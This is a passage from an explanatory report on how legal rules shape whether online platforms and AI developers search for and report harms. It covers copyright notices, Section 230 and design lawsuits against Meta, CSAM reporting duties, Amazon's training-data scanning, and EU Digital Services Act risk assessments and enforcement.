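YouTube's later behaviour counts against the simplest version of the *Zeran* prediction. Its Content ID system compares uploads with reference files from copyright owners, and in the first half of 2021 it generated more than 720 million claims, about 99 percent of all copyright claims on the site. No statute required YouTube to build it. But owners can choose to take the advertising revenue from a matching video instead of removing it, so both they and YouTube earn money. Few people would pay to leave a defamatory post online, so Content ID is weak evidence about how a notice rule would work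 for defamation.

Under the copyright rule, services count notices and removals. They also need some record of complaints against each account to identify repeat infringers. Nobody has to count the infringing copies that owners missed or the lawful videos removed by mistake.

### Cox v. Sony

A safe harbour matters to a company only if it would otherwise be liable. In March 2026 the Supreme Court made liability much less likely for companies that merely know about infringement.

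Sony and other music companies sued Cox Communications, an internet provider, in 2018 because it had kept serving subscribers after repeated notices that they were downloading music illegally. The notices covered more than 160,000 instances, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Cox could not use the safe harbour because a court had earlier found that it lacked a reasonable policy for terminating repeat infringers.

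The jury awarded $1 billion. It found the infringement wilful, which raises the maximum damages under the Copyright Act from $30,000 to $150,000 for each work, as the Congressional Research Service explains. Many notices could therefore help establish both that the company was liable and that it should pay up to five times as much.

Cox had already responded to that kind of pressure by refusing to read one sender's notices. In the earlier case, brought by the music company BMG, a federal appeals court described how Cox had blacklisted Rightscorp, a firm that sent notices for copyright owners. Cox objected to the settlement offers in Rightscorp's notices and deleted the notices unread. Rightscorp went on to send millions of notices for BMG, and Cox never viewed any of them.

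The Supreme Court unanimously threw out the $1 billion verdict. According to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the Court held that Cox was not liable for contributing to its users' infringement because it had neither induced them to infringe nor provided a service tailored to infringement. Until then, lower courts had generally held a company liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. Ochoa (2026) writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority opinion seems to reject that standard.

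Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had gone too far. In their view, internet providers no longer face "any realistic probability of secondary liability" and so have little reason to meet the safe harbour's conditions. Justice Thomas replied for the majority that the safe harbour cannot make anyone liable and "merely creates new defenses from liability" (quoted by TechSpot).

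The ruling moves copyright closer to Section 230. An access provider can now read every notice, and even study which of its customers infringe, without becoming liable for that alone. It can also delete the notices unread at little legal risk. Video hosts have more reason than access providers to keep their systems running, because vicarious liability still applies to a company that profits directly from infringement and has the right and ability to stop it, even if the company doesn't know about the infringement. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress might examine whether providers stop complying.

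### EU hosting law and the "good Samaritan" article

The EU Digital Services Act has a notice rule much like the American copyright one, but it covers every kind of illegal content, from defamation to counterfeit goods. Under Article 6, a host is not liable for what users store if it has no actual knowledge of illegal content, or if it removes the content promptly once it knows. To be protected from damages claims, the host must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. A user's notice gives the host actual knowledge if a diligent host could tell from it, without a detailed legal examination, that the content was illegal.

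Article 8 prohibits EU countries from imposing a general obligation on hosts to monitor what they store or to seek out illegal activity. It has much the same effect as the American bar on duties to monitor, though authorities can still order a host to deal with specific material.

Article 7 addresses the Prodigy problem. European hosts had worried that active moderation would make them look too involved in the content to qualify for protection. Under Article 7, a host does not lose its protection solely because it voluntarily investigates to find and remove illegal content, as long as it does so diligently and in good faith. The EU's Court of Justice had moved towards this rule in 2021, when it held in a case about YouTube that measures to detect infringing videos did not in themselves give the site an active role in the infringement.

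Under Article 7, a host does not lose its protection merely because it screens content, but it can lose protection because of what it finds. According to the act's preamble, a host can obtain actual knowledge through its own investigations as well as through notices. On the invented board, a host that screens keeps its protection for the two defamatory messages it never noticed, but may lose it for the two that a moderator opened and wrongly judged lawful. That leaves it exposed on two messages, compared with four under the Prodigy rule and none for a host that never looked.

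That remaining penalty varies with the content. A moderator who finds a video of a beheading can delete it in seconds, so knowing about it is almost no burden to the host. If a post accuses a local builder of fraud, the host may be unable to find out whether it is true. A host that reviews such posts has to make legal judgments it could have put off until someone complained, so Article 7 probably helps least with the kinds of harm that are hardest to judge. With automated screening, it is also unclear when a classifier's score (say, a 60 percent chance that a post is illegal) amounts to knowledge.

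The act requires all but the smallest hosts to publish figures at least once a year. They must report how many notices they received for each type of alleged illegality, what they did about them and the median time they took. They must also describe the moderation they carried out on their own initiative and give error rates for automated tools. This is far more than American law requires, but most of the figures concern how the host handled cases it already knew about. A host could achieve a short median time by deleting every reported post without reading it. Under Article 8, hosts generally need not estimate how much illegal content goes unreported, although the largest platforms have a separate duty to assess risks.

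### FOSTA: adding a knowledge standard to an immunity

In 2018 Congress passed FOSTA, which made an exception to Section 230 for sex trafficking. Trafficking victims can now sue a website in some circumstances, and states can bring certain criminal charges. The standard depends on what the site's operators knew, because FOSTA defines taking part in a trafficking venture as "knowingly assisting, supporting, or facilitating" it. The law also created a federal crime of running a website with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, with a longer sentence for operators who recklessly disregard the fact that they are contributing to trafficking.

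These standards give a site mixed reasons to search its advertisements. A search that misses some trafficking may help prove that the site knew what was going on, but a prosecutor may call a refusal to search reckless. A site can avoid both risks by closing the part of the service where the problem arises, and some did so at once. Two days after FOSTA passed Congress in March 2018, Craigslist shut its American personal advertisements, saying it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. Reddit banned several forums about escorts the same week.

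The evidence on FOSTA's effects is hard to interpret because federal authorities used older statutes to seize Backpage, the largest site for sex advertisements, on 6 April, five days before FOSTA became law. A fall in advertisements that spring could be due to the seizure, to FOSTA or to both.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2021 that the market had since broken up and that many sites had moved abroad, making it harder for investigators to gather evidence. In a 2019 document cited in the report, the FBI said its ability to find victims and traffickers had fallen significantly after Backpage closed. By the time of the report, prosecutors had used the new criminal offence in FOSTA only once. These findings concern what the police could detect, and there is much less public evidence on whether the sites that stayed open searched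 their own pages more or less than before.

Courts have since narrowed the civil exception. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected a suit against Reddit over sexual images of children posted on the site, brought by people pictured in them or their parents. It held that the exception applies only if a site itself knowingly took part in trafficking, and that turning a blind eye to users' posts was not enough. The ruling leaves sites little civil incentive to search for such material, and a site that does search and then carries on regardless could give plaintiffs proof of knowing participation. FOSTA also doesn't require anyone to report figures, so a site need not record how many suspicious advertisements it found or how many victims asked it for help.

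### Whether claims about design escape Section 230

All of these rules concern material that users post. In recent years claimants have increasingly sued over the product itself, arguing that features such as infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts as the user scrolls, are harmful whatever the posts contain. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* (2026), a commentary by a privacy lawyer and a consultant, describes this as a shift from content to conduct.

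A claim about a feature depends on evidence of what its designers knew and what else they could have built, whereas a claim about a defamatory post needs little evidence beyond the post itself. The commentary urges companies to involve lawyers from the earliest stages of design. That advice could lead a company to examine risks sooner, but the company could also write less down, or route more of its research through lawyers in the hope of keeping it privileged.

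No court had ruled definitively on design claims when the largest group of cases neared trial. Reuters counted more than 3,000 federal suits against Meta and other companies, according to KSL's *US court rules Meta, other tech firms must face thousands of lawsuits*. The trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had ruled that Section 230 barred claims over some features but had let other claims proceed. She was sceptical of the claim that the companies failed to warn users, but allowed it to continue "for now".

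Meta appealed before trial. American defendants must usually wait until a case is over to appeal, except to protect certain rights that a trial would destroy, such as a right not to face trial. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not a right to avoid trial. Meta can raise that defence again on appeal after a final judgment, so the court had no power to hear the appeal yet. Companies can still win under Section 230 regardless of what they knew, but they may have to go through a trial first.

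Whether a law gives companies immunity from suit or only from liability affects what outsiders can learn. As an example of how Congress writes immunity from suit, the Ninth Circuit cited an antitrust statute that spares defendants "the cost, burden, and risk of discovery and trial". Section 230 has no such wording, so a company that eventually wins may by then have handed over its internal research and seen some of it read out in court. "A trial is how the public finds out what Meta knew", the claimants' lawyers told Reuters after the ruling.

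Stanciuc (2026) points out in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* that the ruling left the main legal question open. Meta is also pressing that question in state court. In March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing platforms that harmed a young woman. Meta has asked the judge to set the verdict aside, arguing that she was addicted to third-party content rather than the platforms themselves, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

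In New Mexico, the judge had to apply Section 230 twice, first to decide whether Meta was liable and then to decide what it must do. On liability, the First Judicial District Court held on 6 August that the statute did not bar the state's claim that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, because the claim concerned platform design and not third-party content. The court relied partly on a case in which an appeals court allowed a suit against Snapchat over a filter that displayed users' speed, and on another that treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own expression.

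The judge refused to order Meta to change autoplay, infinite scroll or its recommendation algorithms. He found that these features, along with like counts, combine to encourage addictive or problematic use among adolescents. But they also determine how users see other people's posts, so an order to change them risked violating Section 230 and the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. He was also reluctant to restrict Meta alone when its competitors use the same features. This refusal fits awkwardly with the part of the judgment on liability. If recommendations count as a company's own expression there, it is hard to see why Section 230 should protect them from an order, though the First Amendment still might.

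He was willing to act on features he considered further removed from content. Meta must hide like counts by default for users under 18, the change it tested in Project Daisy six years earlier. It must also stop most push notifications to these users at night and during school hours, and limit their use to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram.

The judge relied mainly on disclosure for the features he would not order Meta to change. Meta must show users screens about the platforms' risks and the tools for managing them. It must also keep its research library open to qualified outside researchers, and university review boards, not Meta, will decide who qualifies. Twice a year, it must file public reports on its compliance. None of these orders requires Meta to measure how much harm infinite scroll or its algorithms cause.

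The New Mexico First Judicial District Court also criticized the state's proposals on algorithms as "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". To propose something measurable, a state would need to know how much a given change to the algorithm reduces a given harm, and Meta is far better placed than any state to run the experiments that would show this.

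## Child sexual abuse material: a duty to report without a duty to search

The New Mexico judge did order Meta to measure one harm, child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which means images and videos that show the sexual abuse of children. Meta must report how often it detects new CSAM and raise that rate by 5 percent over five years. His order builds on a federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 2258A, which governs whether a company must look for this material, what it must keep and whom it must tell.

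### What the statute requires

An online provider must report an apparent violation "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge" of it, according to Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers*. The report goes to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes it on to the police. NCMEC is a nonprofit that Congress established for this work, and it receives money from both the government and technology companies.

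A company that files a report must preserve the material for a year. A company that knowingly refuses to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence if its service has at least 100 million monthly users, and up to $600,000 if it has fewer, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*. For repeat offences, the maximums are $1 million and $850,000. An older text of the statute, reproduced by the legal scholar Zachary Kaufman, sets the maximum for a first offence at $150,000.

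The statute does not require a provider to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for violations. It also does not specify what a report must contain (The Washington Times, 2026), so a company can comply by sending a file with no indication of who uploaded it or where.

A duty that depends on knowledge gives companies a reason not to scan, yet many of the largest do. That knowledge is unusually easy to get here. Software can compute a *hash*, a short code that identifies an image, and compare it with the hashes of known abuse images without anyone looking at the image. Deleting a match requires no difficult legal judgment. Section 2258B also protects providers from most claims over the reports they make.

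Scanning is still voluntary. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies that had chosen to use them, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Some other companies get hashes from other sources.

A duty to report can change what companies disclose even without a duty to search. In 2024 the REPORT Act extended the duty to child sex trafficking and online enticement, in which an adult contacts a child for sexual purposes. Trafficking reports rose from 5,976 in the first half of 2024 to 62,891 in the first half of 2025, according to NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call*. Trafficking itself is very unlikely to have grown tenfold in a year, so companies probably had evidence of some such cases before the Act and either did not report it or reported it under another heading.

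### Who reports, and how usefully

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025. More than 2,000 companies have registered to send reports, but just over 300 sent any that year, and five companies sent more than three quarters of the total. Some of the companies that sent none may have had nothing to report, while others may not have searched for the material.

Apple is the best-known example of a large company that reports very little. It made 267 reports in 2023, while Google made 1.47 million and Meta made more than 30.6 million, according to *West Virginia Attorney General Sues Apple*, from the state attorney general's office. The state sued Apple in February 2026 under its consumer-protection law, arguing that a company with such tight control over its devices and cloud storage can't claim to carry the material unknowingly. iDrop News' *West Virginia Sues Apple, Alleging iCloud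 is a ‘Safe Haven’ for CSAM* quotes an Apple executive's message that the company had "chosen to not know in enough places where we really cannot say" how much of the material it carries.

That message is strong evidence of deliberate ignorance, but ignorance does not violate section 2258A, so West Virginia needs another legal basis for its claim. Apple will probably also argue that a duty to scan users' files is a duty to monitor third-party content, which Section 230 generally rules out.

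Companies that send many reports don't necessarily help the police much. In March 2026 NCMEC wrote to Senator Chuck Grassley about eight companies that together sent 81 percent of the 2025 reports. The table draws on the summary in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026).

| Company | Reports in 2025 | Main faults NCMEC described |
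|---|---|---|
| Meta | nearly 11 million | Poor quality in many of its 1.2 million enticement and trafficking reports; duplicates |
| TikTok | over 3.6 million | Routinely reported content unrelated to child exploitation |
| Amazon AI Services | over 1.1 million | No location or suspect details in any report |
| Snapchat | over 752,000 | Police called over 80 percent of the reports they gave feedback on inactionable |
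| Discord | nearly 490,000 | Missing account details; reports of adult content and gore |
| xAI | over 135,000 | Over 90 percent at first inactionable |
| Grindr | over 111,000 | Only 4 percent had location information, down from 35 percent in 2024 |
| Roblox | over 65,000 | Few reports of groups that coerce children into harming themselves |

The Roblox entry is unusual because NCMEC could compare the company's reports with an outside source, a comparison that doesn't exist for most companies. NCMEC had received many public complaints about such groups on Roblox, so the company's low count suggested a failure to detect or report them.

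NCMEC's *Data Insights* warns that its figures measure the level of reporting, not how common these crimes are or how many children are abused. Of the 29.4 million images that companies submitted in 2025, fewer than half were unique. Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Meta's reports fell by almost two thirds between 2023 and 2025, but in that period Meta began encrypting personal messages on Messenger end to end by default, which prevents it from reading them, and NCMEC began letting companies bundle related reports.

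Meta (2026) told Grassley it was "disappointed" by how NCMEC had characterised its reporting, but all eight companies made changes. By August, NCMEC considered their reporting "significantly improved", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Grindr had resubmitted about 7,000 reports with better location data and promised to do the same for another 54,000. The companies already had at least some of the missing information, but because the statute does not require them to report it, they supplied it only after a Senate chairman publicly criticised them.

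The statute doesn't require companies to publish anything about their searches either. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), a study of how reliable the available data is, had to rely on what 15 technology firms chose to disclose, along with figures from NCMEC and another nonprofit. But NCMEC publishes the number of reports from each company, so outsiders can at least see which companies report almost nothing.

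### Why Congress has not required a search

The Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, is the main legal obstacle to requiring companies like Apple to scan for child sexual abuse material. Police generally need a warrant to open someone's private files, but a company can scan its own servers for its own reasons without one because the amendment doesn't restrict private parties.

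But a private party can become an agent of the government if the government compels or strongly encourages the search. The Supreme Court applied this principle in 1989 to railways that tested their staff for drugs under federal regulations. If Congress ordered every email provider to scan attachments, a defendant could argue that the provider had searched his account for the government without a warrant. A court that agreed might exclude the images and any evidence police found by following them up. A duty to search could therefore lead to fewer convictions even as providers detected more material.

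Courts have generally rejected this argument when providers scan voluntarily, partly because section 2258A leaves the decision to them. A mandate might also survive. The Supreme Court treated the railway tests as government searches but upheld them as reasonable for the sake of safety, and a court might say the same of scanning for known abuse images. But by imposing a mandate, Congress would put a large number of prosecutions at risk.

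The Fourth Amendment also affects what happens after a company finds suspected abuse material. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit considered an email with four images attached. AOL's software had matched one of them to a known abuse image, but nobody at AOL had opened the email. An NCMEC analyst then opened it and viewed all four. The court held that NCMEC was part of the government, or at least its agent, and that opening the email was a search.

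Police can usually look at a file without a warrant if a company's employee has already viewed it, because that private search exposed its contents. They may need a warrant if only software has examined the file. A company that sends reports without human review saves money and spares its staff distressing work, but creates more work for police and judges.

### The New Mexico detection rate

The commander of New Mexico's internet crimes unit, Jonathan Talley, testified that about 75 percent of Meta's reports in the state required a warrant because nobody at Meta had reviewed them. That was a higher rate than for any other platform. He also called most of Meta's reports "junk tips". Talley works for the department that brought the case, but the First Judicial District Court accepted his evidence, and national figures are consistent with it. The Washington Times reported that police had closed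 28 percent of Facebook reports and 36 percent of Instagram reports because the reports contained too little information to open an investigation.

The judge ordered Meta to have a person review every report of new CSAM that users in New Mexico post or receive, before the report goes to NCMEC. "New" presumably means material that isn't already on a list of known images. Meta can still report matches to known images without review, so the order may not eliminate the warrants.

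Within 30 days Meta also had to give NCMEC and the state its current rate of detecting new CSAM, as a baseline. It must report the rate at least once a year, and after five years the rate must be at least 5 percent better. The five-year period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

The order does not define the rate. The most useful definition would be the share of all new CSAM on the platform that Meta finds. A simpler one would be the number of items it finds in a year. Suppose users share 1,000 new abusive images in one year and Meta detects 400, and five years later they share 1,500 and Meta detects 450. Under the simpler definition, Meta has met the target because the count has risen by 12.5 percent, even though the share it finds has fallen from 40 to 30 percent.

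The opposite can happen if Meta's other safeguards work. The judge also ordered Meta to stop recommending teenagers' accounts to adults. If users then share only 500 new images and Meta detects 250, its detection rate rises from 40 to 50 percent, but it misses a target based on the number detected.

Nobody can calculate the share directly, because nobody knows how many images Meta missed. Sampling content views, as Meta does for its prevalence metrics, works badly for something this rare. If one view in ten million showed new CSAM, reviewers would have to check an average of ten million views to find one case. With much less reviewing, Meta could take images that users reported and staff confirmed, and count how many its software had already flagged. If the software had flagged 80 out of 200, Meta could estimate that it detects 40 percent. But people who trade such images privately rarely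 report each other, so Meta could not rely on this estimate for the material they share.

The state could still learn something about Meta's effort from a consistent count. Human review should stop Meta from inflating the count by flagging innocent pictures, and the target gives Meta a reason to keep searching even though each detection now costs more. The target is modest. If Meta finds 40 percent at the start, a 5 percent improvement takes it to 42 percent. Meta also calculates its own baseline, and a low baseline makes the target easier to reach. The judge refused to appoint a monitor, partly because he found the state's proposal vague, so New Mexico will have to check the figures itself.

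A state court has now ordered Meta to detect more CSAM and to have employees look at what it finds, so defendants in New Mexico could argue that these are no longer private searches. The judgment does not address this problem. Defendants may well lose, since Meta was scanning long before the order, but the order strengthens their argument.

### Amazon's training data

AI developers face the same choice about whether to search the images they collect from the web for training. In January 2026 The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, revealed that Amazon had reported hundreds of thousands of suspected items from its training data in 2025, and had removed them before training. AI-related reports to NCMEC rose from 67,000 in 2024 to more than a million in 2025, mostly because of Amazon. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM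 Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* objected that news coverage had presented the rise as a surge in AI-generated abuse images, when most of the reports came from vetting training data.

Most of the items were not CSAM. In a letter to Grassley that April, Amazon (2026) said it had flagged 1,098,047 items, and that human reviewers had since confirmed 4,376 as CSAM and found the other 99.6 percent to be false positives. Amazon retracted those 1,093,671 reports, which had made up about 5 percent of all reports the CyberTipline received in 2025.

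Amazon had deliberately set its software to accept loose matches, which catches cropped or altered copies but also unrelated pictures. Amazon scanned "billions" of items. If that means two billion, the software flagged about one innocent item in 1,800. CSAM was so rare in the data that even this low error rate produced 250 false reports for every true one.

The legal incentives favoured over-reporting. A company can be fined for knowingly failing to report but not for an honest mistake, so reporting every match was the cautious choice for Amazon, though not for investigators. Amazon Photos, the company's storage service, has people verify its matches and reported 21,437 images in the same year.

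Amazon's choices about which records to keep also affected what it could report. An Amazon representative told NCMEC that the systems "were intentionally designed not to collect or retain information" about the content or the user behind it. In January a spokesperson told Bloomberg that Amazon did not have the data for an actionable report. By late April it had found web addresses for at least some of the confirmed items and sent them to NCMEC, which could then try to get the images taken down. Amazon now has people check matches from the public web before it reports them.

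The confirmed total of 4,376 is a minimum, because the software looked only for known images. Other developers disclose less. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they had scanned training data and reported what they found. Meta and Anthropic also scan, and Anthropic had reported nothing from its training data. An NCMEC official described the other companies' reports as "a handful", which is hard to reconcile with NCMEC's letter to Grassley, which listed over 12,000 reports of CSAM in training data separately from Amazon's.

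### Testing whether a model can produce it

An image generator whose training data contains no child sexual abuse material may still be able to produce it by combining what it learned from ordinary photographs of children and from adult pornography. For most harms, a developer would check by asking the model for the prohibited output. Here, that test could create an illegal image, which the tester would then possess.

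Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess CSAM, including computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from photographs of a real child. The law has no general exception for safety testing. Defendants have a defence if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, but a serious test might involve thousands of prompts. The law on images of imaginary children is less settled, since the Supreme Court struck down a broad ban in 2002 but obscene images can still be illegal. A tester can't know in advance which kind of image the model will produce. Prosecutors may be unlikely to charge a developer acting in good faith, but the employee typing the prompts would still face some legal risk.

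Developers can more safely measure how often a model refuses requests for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), stopping the system before it generates anything. This tests the safeguards but does not show what the model could generate without them, which matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights and anyone can remove its filters. Amazon states that it is "not aware of any instances" of its models generating CSAM, but this offers limited reassurance because the law prevents Amazon from running the most direct test of whether they can.

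The same laws also restrict how outside researchers can work. In 2023 David Thiel, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, examined LAION-5B, a public list of billions of links to images that developers had used to train models. He used hash matching and sent suspect links to a Canadian child-protection centre for checking, so that he did not have to view or keep the images. The study confirmed more than 1,000 instances of abuse material. Hash matching can find known images in a dataset, but it can't identify newly generated ones because their hashes aren't on any list.

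In November 2025, the UK government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection groups, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models without committing an offence. The scheme would not require testing, though the NSPCC, a children's charity, argued that it should.

In the United States, Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced the PROACTIV AI Data Act in 2025. The bill would have a federal agency write voluntary guidance on screening training data for CSAM, and would give developers who follow it some protection from liability. That would help a company that wants to scan its data but do little for one that wants to test what a finished model can produce.

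## The EU Digital Services Act and the duty to assess risk

American law mostly lets online services decide whether to look for harm, even child sexual abuse. In the EU, Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires the largest services to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks arising from their design or use. They must do this at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. A company can therefore break the law by failing to study a harm, even if nobody can prove an injury.

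The act doesn't define systemic risk or specify how to measure it. Almost every step of the assessment requires choosing a metric, and the company usually makes that choice.

### Which services count as very large

The duty applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Each company publishes its own user count every six months, and the European Commission decides which services to designate as very large.

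Companies and regulators can disagree about how to count users. The fashion retailer Zalando, which sells its own stock alongside that of other sellers, declared about 30 million monthly users for the part of its business that counts as a platform. The Commission used the figure for the whole site, more than 83 million. In September 2025 the EU's General Court sided with the Commission because Zalando could not tell which of those users had seen other sellers' listings. When liability depends on what a company knew, a gap in its records often helps it, but here the gap counted against Zalando.

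On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. Its declared figure of 159.1 million users covers only people who use ChatGPT's search function (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). It is unclear how much of ChatGPT beyond search OpenAI will have to assess. For example, a teenager may talk to the chatbot about self-harm without it searching the web. The Commission could argue that OpenAI must assess such conversations too, because Article 34 also covers a service's "related systems".

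### Assessing and reducing the risks

Article 34 lists four groups of risk:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom of expression
- harm to civic debate, elections and public security
- gender-based violence, and harm to public health, children, or people's physical and mental well-being

The company must consider how severe and probable each risk is, and how its recommendation, moderation and advertising systems affect that risk. It must also keep the documents supporting its assessment for three years.

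The company chooses how to assess each risk. If the photo-sharing service were very large, it would have to include teenagers' mental health in its assessment, but it could do this by running an experiment on like counts, surveying its users, or summarising published research on social media in general. The summary would be the cheapest option and the least likely to reveal a problem with the company's own product.

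Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks. The company chooses both the measures and the evidence that they work, although the Commission can issue guidelines. A platform that introduces a screen-time reminder might report how many teenagers saw it, which is easy to count, or the more informative figure of how much less they used the app at night.

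### Audits and outside researchers

Under Article 37 the company must pay for an independent audit every year, and it hires the auditor itself. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the detailed rules. The act limits conflicts of interest by, for example, barring auditors from charging a fee that depends on the result or auditing the same company for more than ten years in a row. The auditor gives an opinion on each duty (positive, positive with comments, or negative), and the company must respond to any recommendations within a month. The auditor decides what to test, but starts from benchmarks the company provides.

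Article 40 lets outside researchers approved by a national regulator use a platform's internal data to answer their own questions about systemic risks, under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request if it does not have the data, or if handing it over would endanger security or trade secrets. Researchers can't demand the results of an experiment the company never ran. They may still be able to get usage logs and analyze them, which is more than most claimants can do through discovery, though logs alone rarely show what caused a change in mood.

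### What the companies have published

Companies must publish their risk assessments and audits within three months of receiving the audit report, and they can remove confidential information. The first companies were designated in April 2023 and had to assess their risks by that August, but because publication can wait for the audit, the public did not see their reports until November 2024. A second batch of reports followed in late 2025.

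The early reports were better at counting prohibited material than at measuring harm. Snap, for example, judged the likelihood of many risks on Snapchat partly by sampling public posts and checking how many broke its rules, much as Meta does for its prevalence metrics. Companies more often rated effects on mental health as low, medium or high, and listed their safeguards alongside. In March 2025 the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe and other civil-society groups reviewed the first reports. They found that the companies focused on what users posted, wrote less about their own design choices, and gave little data on whether their safeguards worked.

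Risk ratings are hard for outsiders to check. A company might score a risk at 4 out of 5 for likelihood and 5 out of 5 for severity, and multiply the two to get 20 out of 25. If it judges that its safeguards remove 60 percent of the risk, the score falls to 8 and the company reports the remaining risk as moderate. Outsiders cannot show that the 60 percent figure is wrong unless the company publishes its evidence.

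Meta's reports show that a company can assess a risk every year without reducing it much. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta identified the risk, but it stayed largely unchanged across the company's first four annual reports. Meta publishes the number of scam advertisements it removes. The Commission instead counted how often people in the EU saw them, which is closer to a measure of harm, and found billions of impressions.

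### Counting moderation decisions

The Commission has more control over the routine figures. Article 15 requires transparency reports from nearly all online services, Article 24 adds further duties for platforms, and Article 42 makes the largest services report every six months. At first companies used their own formats, which made the reports hard to compare. In November 2024 the Commission adopted a common template with fixed categories and reporting periods. Companies began collecting data for it in July 2025, and the first reports using it were due in early 2026.

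Platforms also have to explain to users why they removed or restricted a post. Article 24 requires them to send a copy of each explanation, called a *statement of reasons*, to a public database that the Commission runs. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci examined 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. They found that platforms filled in the forms in different ways and that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent. X's records were the most inconsistent.

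Drolsbach and Pröllochs found that TikTok reported over 350 times as many moderation decisions per user as X. TikTok may have stricter rules, search harder or report more of its decisions. The database doesn't show how much each contributes, but TikTok can't have had 350 times as much harmful content. Kaushal and colleagues (2024) studied 131 million records and found that platforms overwhelmingly cited their own terms of service rather than the law. These counts therefore change when a platform changes its policy, as Meta's removal figures do.

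### How the complaint form affects the count

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which came before the Digital Services Act, shows how easily a company can change a figure it has to report. The law applied in full from January 2018 and required large social networks to remove manifestly unlawful posts within 24 hours of a complaint. Networks that received more than 100 complaints a year also had to publish complaint figures twice a year.

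For the first half of 2018, Twitter reported about 265,000 complaints, YouTube about 215,000, and Facebook 886. Facebook had counted only complaints submitted through a special NetzDG form, which was harder to find than the ordinary button for reporting a post. Most users who objected to a post presumably used the button, and Facebook handled those complaints under its own rules.

In July 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million for an incomplete report that gave the public a distorted picture of complaints about unlawful posts. Facebook said its reports complied with the law and that the law was unclear. Whatever Facebook intended, the easiest way to report fewer complaints was to make the complaint form hard to find, which also made it harder for the company to learn about unlawful posts.

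The same problem arose under the Digital Services Act. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had made it unnecessarily hard for users to report illegal content. On 30 November 2026 it made Meta's commitments to fix this legally binding. Users will reach the reporting tool in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). Meta will also remove messages suggesting that users consult a lawyer before reporting. The number of notices will probably rise once the new tool is in place, and readers of Meta's next reports might mistake this for an increase in illegal content.

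### Enforcement so far

The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the act, and up to 1 percent for giving incorrect or misleading information. It must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, but it doesn't have to calculate the harm in money or prove what caused a particular person's injury.

The table sorts the main cases by what the company did wrong, or allegedly did wrong. Preliminary findings are accusations that the company can still answer.

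| Company and subject | Date | Stage | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: paid verification badges, advertising archive, researchers' access to data | December 2025 | €120 million fine | Disclose |
| Four pornography sites: access by children | March 2026 | Preliminary | Measure and mitigate |
| Meta: children under 13 | April 2026 | Preliminary | Measure and mitigate |
| Temu: illegal products | May 2026 | €200 million fine | Measure |
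| TikTok: repetitive recommendations | November 2026 | Preliminary | Measure and mitigate |
| Temu: checks on products and sellers | November 2026 | Preliminary | Mitigate |
| Meta: scam advertisements | December 2026 | Preliminary | Measure and mitigate |

The fine against X was the first under the act. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to comply, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

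The fine on Temu, a Chinese-owned online marketplace, is the clearest case of a company being penalised for not measuring harm. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that Temu based its 2024 risk assessment on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site. Temu seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal goods, and did not properly examine whether its recommendations and paid influencers helped to sell them.

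To prove this, the European Commission needed its own measurement, so it had an independent testing organisation buy products from the site anonymously. A "very high percentage" of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained chemicals above the legal limit or parts that could choke a child. In its announcement, the Commission criticises Temu for a vague assessment but gives no figures for either failure rate.

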